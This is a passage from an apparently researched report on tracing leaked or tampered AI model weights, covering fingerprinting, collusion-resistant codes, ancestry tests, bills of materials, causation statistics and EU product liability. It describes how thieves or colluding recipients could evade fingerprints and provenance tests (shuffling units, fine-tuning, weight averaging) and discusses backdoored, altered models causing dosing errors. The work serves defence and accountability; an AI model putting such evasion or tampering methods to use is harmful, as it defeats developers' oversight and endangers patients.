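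A fingerprint also identifies an organisation, not a person. After outsiders gained access to Anthropic's Mythos Preview in 2026, David Lindner, a security executive at another company, told Fortune (2026) that thousands of people across the 40 companies allowed to use the model probably had access. If the weights had also leaked, a fingerprint would only have narrowed the search to one company.

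A fingerprint also does not prove that the recipient leaked the copy. A thief may have stolen it from the recipient or from the developer. The developer could also recreate the recipient's copy and leak it to frame the recipient. A log of who handled each copy would help settle such a dispute.

Fingerprints make integrity checks harder too. Each partner's weights differ slightly, so the developer has to sign a separate manifest for each partner, and partners can no longer detect a targeted alteration by comparing hashes with each other. A trained fingerprint is also technically a backdoor, though a harmless one. The agency, which already worries about hidden behaviour, might reasonably refuse a model that contains hundreds of them.

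### When recipients pool their copies

Two or more recipients can work together to hide the source of a leak. If every copy has completely different fingerprints, they can send each prompt to all their copies and refuse to answer whenever the replies differ, so that the fingerprints never show.

To stop colluders from evading identification, Nasery and colleagues give each fingerprint to a random subset of the copies. In one experiment, they simulated 2,048 copies and 2,048 fingerprints, with each copy having a 0.243 probability of receiving any given fingerprint. Each copy held about 500 fingerprints, and any three copies had about 29 in common. Three colluders who refused to answer whenever their copies disagreed would still give the replies for those 29. Each colluder's copy contains all 29, while an innocent recipient's copy contains about seven of them, so the developer can tell them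 apart. Detection was nearly perfect with this many fingerprints, even when the colluders used other strategies.

This is far more efficient than making every pair of copies share some fingerprints, as *Hey, That's My Model!* (Russinovich and Salem, 2024) does. That approach needs at least *N*(*N* − 1) fingerprints for *N* copies, which is six for the developer's three partners but 4.2 million for 2,048 customers.

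Random assignment is an old idea from the fight against film piracy and similar copying. Tardos (2003), in *Optimal Probabilistic Fingerprint Codes*, proved how long a random code must be to catch a group of colluders. Each copy gets a string of bits, and for a model, a 1 could mean that the copy contains a particular fingerprint. The length is

100 × *c*² × ⌈ln(1/*ε*)⌉

where *c* is the largest number of colluders the code has to handle, *ε* is the highest acceptable chance of accusing a particular innocent recipient, and the brackets mean rounding up. For three colluders and *ε* = 0.001, ln(1,000) is about 6.9, which rounds up to 7. The code needs 100 × 9 × 7 = 6,300 bits.

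To create the code, the developer picks a probability *p* for each position and gives each copy a 1 there with that probability. If a copy leaks, the developer scores every recipient on the positions where the leaked copy has a 1. A recipient whose code also has a 1 there gains √((1 − *p*)/*p*) points, and one whose code has a 0 loses √(*p*/(1 − *p*)). If *p* is 0.1, a match adds 3 points and a mismatch subtracts a third of a point. An innocent recipient's gains and losses average out to zero, while at least one colluder's score will almost certainly keep rising. In this example, the developer accuses anyone with more than 420 points.

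The 0.001 chance of a false accusation applies to each innocent recipient separately. Blayer and Tassa's *Improved Versions of Tardos' Fingerprinting Scheme* points out that a developer that wants a 0.001 chance of accusing anyone innocent has to divide *ε* by the number of recipients. With 1,000 customers, the code grows from 6,300 bits to 12,600. The paper also proves that a code about a quarter as long would be enough, and its simulations suggest that a sixteenth of the length may be enough, which would reduce the 6,300 bits to about 400.

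A large language model probably has room for such a code, but an image generator may not. *Efficient, Robust, and Anti-Collusion Fingerprinting of Image Diffusion Models* (2026) warns that existing fingerprints may hold too few bits, and instead makes copies that stop working when somebody combines them. For language models, the weaker point is the proof's assumption that colluders can't change a mark they all share. Fine-tuning can erase shared marks, and Nasery and colleagues leave attacks that combine fine-tuning with collusion to future work.

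Colluders can also average their weights into a single model, which takes no more compute to run than one copy. *BlackCATT* (2026) studied this in federated learning, where several organisations train a shared model together. Ordinary marks in each copy weren't enough to catch the colluders. The marks were more reliable when the developer simulated averaging while adding them. These marks also mostly worked when the colluders mixed layers from different copies instead.

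### Testing a model's ancestry

A developer that didn't fingerprint its copies can still test whether a suspicious model descends from its own, but the test doesn't show which recipient's copy it came from. *ZK-Trace* (2026) notes that proving ownership and identifying a recipient are separate capabilities.

The strongest tests compare weights. The units in a layer have no natural order, so shuffling them consistently doesn't change the model's answers. Because training starts from random numbers, unit 17 in one model has no reason to resemble unit 17 in another trained separately. Fine-tuning normally preserves the order. Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Independence Tests for Language Models*, therefore match each unit in one model with the most similar unit in the other and check whether the matches fall in the same order. Among 210 pairs of models, they found all 69 related pairs,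 including some with a model that had been trained on another 750 billion tokens. The test also confirmed that the leaked Mistral model came from Meta's Llama 2, as Mensch had said.

A thief could defeat this test by shuffling the model's units. Zhu and colleagues' second version resists shuffling, and it still recognised a model after they had retrained any one of its 32 main blocks from scratch. It lacks the first version's exact guarantee against false alarms, but in tests on 141 unrelated pairs of models it behaved much as if it had one.

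When the weights aren't available, the developer has to rely on the suspicious model's answers. In *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025) measure how often two models choose the same next token, then compare that rate with the rates for several unrelated models. They tested this method on over 600 models with up to 4 billion parameters. Between 90% and 95% of the relationships the test reported were real, and it found 80% to 90% of those that existed.

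*Stemma* (Zhang, Safronov and Martin, 2026) describes a newer test, which uses 40 multiple-choice questions that the original model answers wrongly in a way that an unrelated model usually doesn't. In a direct comparison on 56 public models, it found 87.8% of the related pairs at a 1% false alarm rate, while the test by Nikolić and colleagues found 19.4%. Much of the difference came from the prompt format. When every model got plain text without a chat template, the older test was slightly better at ranking pairs overall, though Stemma still found more related pairs at low false alarm rates.

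Neither team tested its method against people deliberately trying to evade detection. Stemma's questions also come from a public set, so a thief could train a stolen model to answer them differently. Zhang and colleagues say the result should never be the only basis for an accusation. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (Vasilakos, 2026) reports a method that withstood adaptive attacks, fine-tuning, quantization and merging. The method tracks how a model's internal activity changes from layer to layer, so it wouldn't work on a service that only returns text.

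Sometimes the only evidence is the text itself. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) relies on models remembering the last part of their training best. The developer shuffled its training data at random, so only a model descended from that training run should show traces of the order. The researchers tested more than 40 cases in which they could query the suspicious model. In all but six, an unrelated model would have had at most about a one in 100 million chance of matching the order as well as the true descendant did.

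The method that used only the text needed several hundred thousand tokens. The other needed only a few hundred, but it also required repeating the last part of the training several times with the data in a different order, which would be expensive for a trillion-parameter model. The clinic's draft prescription is probably too short for either method. Even a longer text would give the same result for all three partners' copies, because they all come from the same training run.

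### Was it altered, and what else is affected?

If the host has saved the suspect files, it can check them against the developer's signed manifest in minutes. A mismatch is harder to interpret if the clinic was using a compressed version, because investigators would have to repeat the compression, and Liu and Tsai found that publishers don't record all the settings needed for that. If the hashes match, somebody may still have altered the model before signing or in the server's memory. Investigators need the developer's training records to check the first possibility and a copy of the memory to check the second.

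Once investigators confirm an alteration, they need to find every model derived from the altered weights. Suppose the host made a 4-bit version of those weights, a customer fine-tuned that version, and another customer merged the result with a different model. All three models may contain the flaw, but they have different names and hashes.

A bill of materials is meant to make this kind of tracing possible. For ordinary software, it is a machine-readable list of a product's components, which a company can search for a faulty one. The two main formats, SPDX and CycloneDX, now have fields for AI, such as a model's datasets and licence. If each model's record also included the hash of the model it came from, the developer could search for the hash of the altered weights, find any models made from them, such as a 4-bit version, and then repeat the search for each of those. If a record didn't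 name the right parent, the search would miss that model and everything derived from it. If 80% of records named the right parent, a chain of three links would be complete only about half the time.

In *From Model to Trust*, Maruseac (2025), who helped create the model-signing standard, proposes combining bills of materials with signatures and the descriptions that developers publish. A company could then check which of its models were trained on a poisoned dataset, ideally before using them. This is a plan for future work, and most of the records it would need are incomplete.

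In *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026) used an automated tool to create bills of materials for 97,940 Hugging Face models, each with more than 100 downloads. The tool scored the bills for completeness, and they averaged 54.3 out of 100, with none above 68.7. These scores overstate completeness, because 20 of the points are for basic fields that every record had. Nearly every record also had a description, but only 211 of the descriptions (0.22%) were meaningful.

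Only 39% of the records named any datasets. If a popular dataset were found to be poisoned, a search of these records would miss any affected model among the other 61%. The tool may have caused some of the gaps, since it can only record information it recognises on a model's page. Erfan and colleagues mention another tool, AIBoMGen, that writes and signs the record during training, when the information is easiest to collect.

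Nikolić and colleagues suggest that ancestry tests could find derived models when the records are missing. False alarms would be a serious problem at this scale. If 100 of the 97,940 models descended from the altered one, a test as accurate as Stemma would find about 88 of them and wrongly flag about 980 others. The test might still be useful as a first step, followed by a comparison of weights.

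A recall also has to reach the people running the models. The developer can call its three partners, and the host can contact its customers. Nobody can contact everyone who has downloaded a public model, or make them delete it.

### Did the alteration cause the harm?

The clinic's model might have made the same mistake without any tampering. Suppose the original model makes a dangerous dosing error once in every 10,000 uses, and the altered copy makes 1.2. To compare their error rates, *p*₁ and *p*₂, an investigator needs about

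7.85 × (*p*₁ + *p*₂) / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

uses of each. The 7.85 comes from accepting a 5% chance of reporting a difference that doesn't exist and a 20% chance of missing a real one. Here, the formula gives 4.3 million uses of each copy, with about 430 errors from the original and 520 from the altered one. If the alteration had doubled the error rate, about 235,000 uses of each would be enough.

A single clinic is unlikely to produce that much data. Pooling data from many customers introduces another problem, because hospitals using one copy may treat sicker patients or ask harder questions than hospitals using the other. A difference in error rates could then come from the users rather than the copies.

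Even a perfect measurement of the two rates wouldn't settle the patient's case. Of every 12 errors by the altered copy, 10 would have happened anyway. With no other evidence, the chance that the alteration caused this error is 2 in 12, or about 17%. The alteration would have to more than double the error rate to be the more likely cause.

Replaying the clinic's prompt can provide much better evidence. If the altered copy gives the wrong dose every time and the original never does, a few dozen runs are convincing. A backdoor is likely to produce this result, as long as the saved prompt includes the trigger. The evidence is weaker when the error depends more on chance. If the altered copy gets the dose wrong in 30% of runs and the original in 10%, the investigator needs about 60 runs of each to detect the difference reliably. Even then, there is a one in three chance that the original would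 also have given the clinic the wrong dose.

Replaying old prompts would also help to measure the overall effect. If the investigator can fix the random choices, so that each copy always repeats its own answer to a given prompt, only the prompts that the copies answer differently matter. The alteration adds one error in every 50,000 uses, so 150,000 saved prompts would have about a 95% chance of including at least one of these errors. That is far fewer than 4.3 million, although somebody would have to check the answers that differ.

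All this depends on having the full prompt. The clinic's software may have added instructions, patient records or search results that nobody saved, and privacy rules may have required the host to delete the rest. The clinic may also have changed the temperature or added an adapter. If it did, the investigator has to test the original model with the same changes, or mistakes caused by the adapter could look like tampering.

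People also act between the output and the injury. A doctor may have approved the prescription without reading it, and a pharmacist may have missed the error. The alteration can still be one of several causes, but the patient will find it harder to show how much it contributed.

### Who has to prove it?

An injured person usually has to prove that the defendant did something wrong and that this caused the injury. Courts in England and the United States generally require proof that these claims are more likely than not to be true, and some European courts expect stronger proof. Based on the error rates alone, the patient's 17% probability would be too low under either standard.

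The EU's new Product Liability Directive makes it easier for some people to claim compensation. It applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, and it treats software, including AI, as a product. An injured patient doesn't have to show that anybody was careless, but still has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the injury.

The directive makes the patient's case easier to prove. If the patient has a plausible claim, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, and must presume a defect if the company refuses. It must also presume a defect if the product did not meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of injury the patient suffered. If the patient proves a defect that typically causes that kind of injury, the court presumes that the defect caused it. When the technology makes proof excessively difficult,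 the patient may only need to show that the product was likely defective or that the defect likely caused the injury. The company can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

Poor cybersecurity can count as a defect. The patient might therefore argue that the product was unsafe because it loaded weights without checking them, and would not have to identify who altered them. A hacker's share of the blame doesn't reduce what the company owes the patient. The company may escape liability if it shows that the defect probably arose after the product left its control. A host that substantially modifies a model may then be liable as if it had made the product, though courts will have to decide whether quantizing a model counts as a substantial modification.

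The duty to disclose covers only evidence that the company has. A company that never saved its prompts or suspect files might have little to hand over, which could weaken the incentive to keep them. The patient could still rely on the rule about excessive difficulty, but would have to persuade the court, without the best evidence, that the claim was likely.

Under the directive, only individuals can claim compensation, and only for death, injury, damage to property they don't use solely for work, and the loss or corruption of data they don't use for work at all. It doesn't cover a business's lost profits, and it exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. Someone harmed by a volunteer's free model might therefore have no claim against the volunteer under the directive, but a company that built the model into its own product could be liable.

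The developer, the cloud host and the evaluator would mostly have to rely on their contracts with each other. Those contracts could require them to save suspect files, prompts and settings for a fixed period, and make whoever fails to produce them bear the loss.
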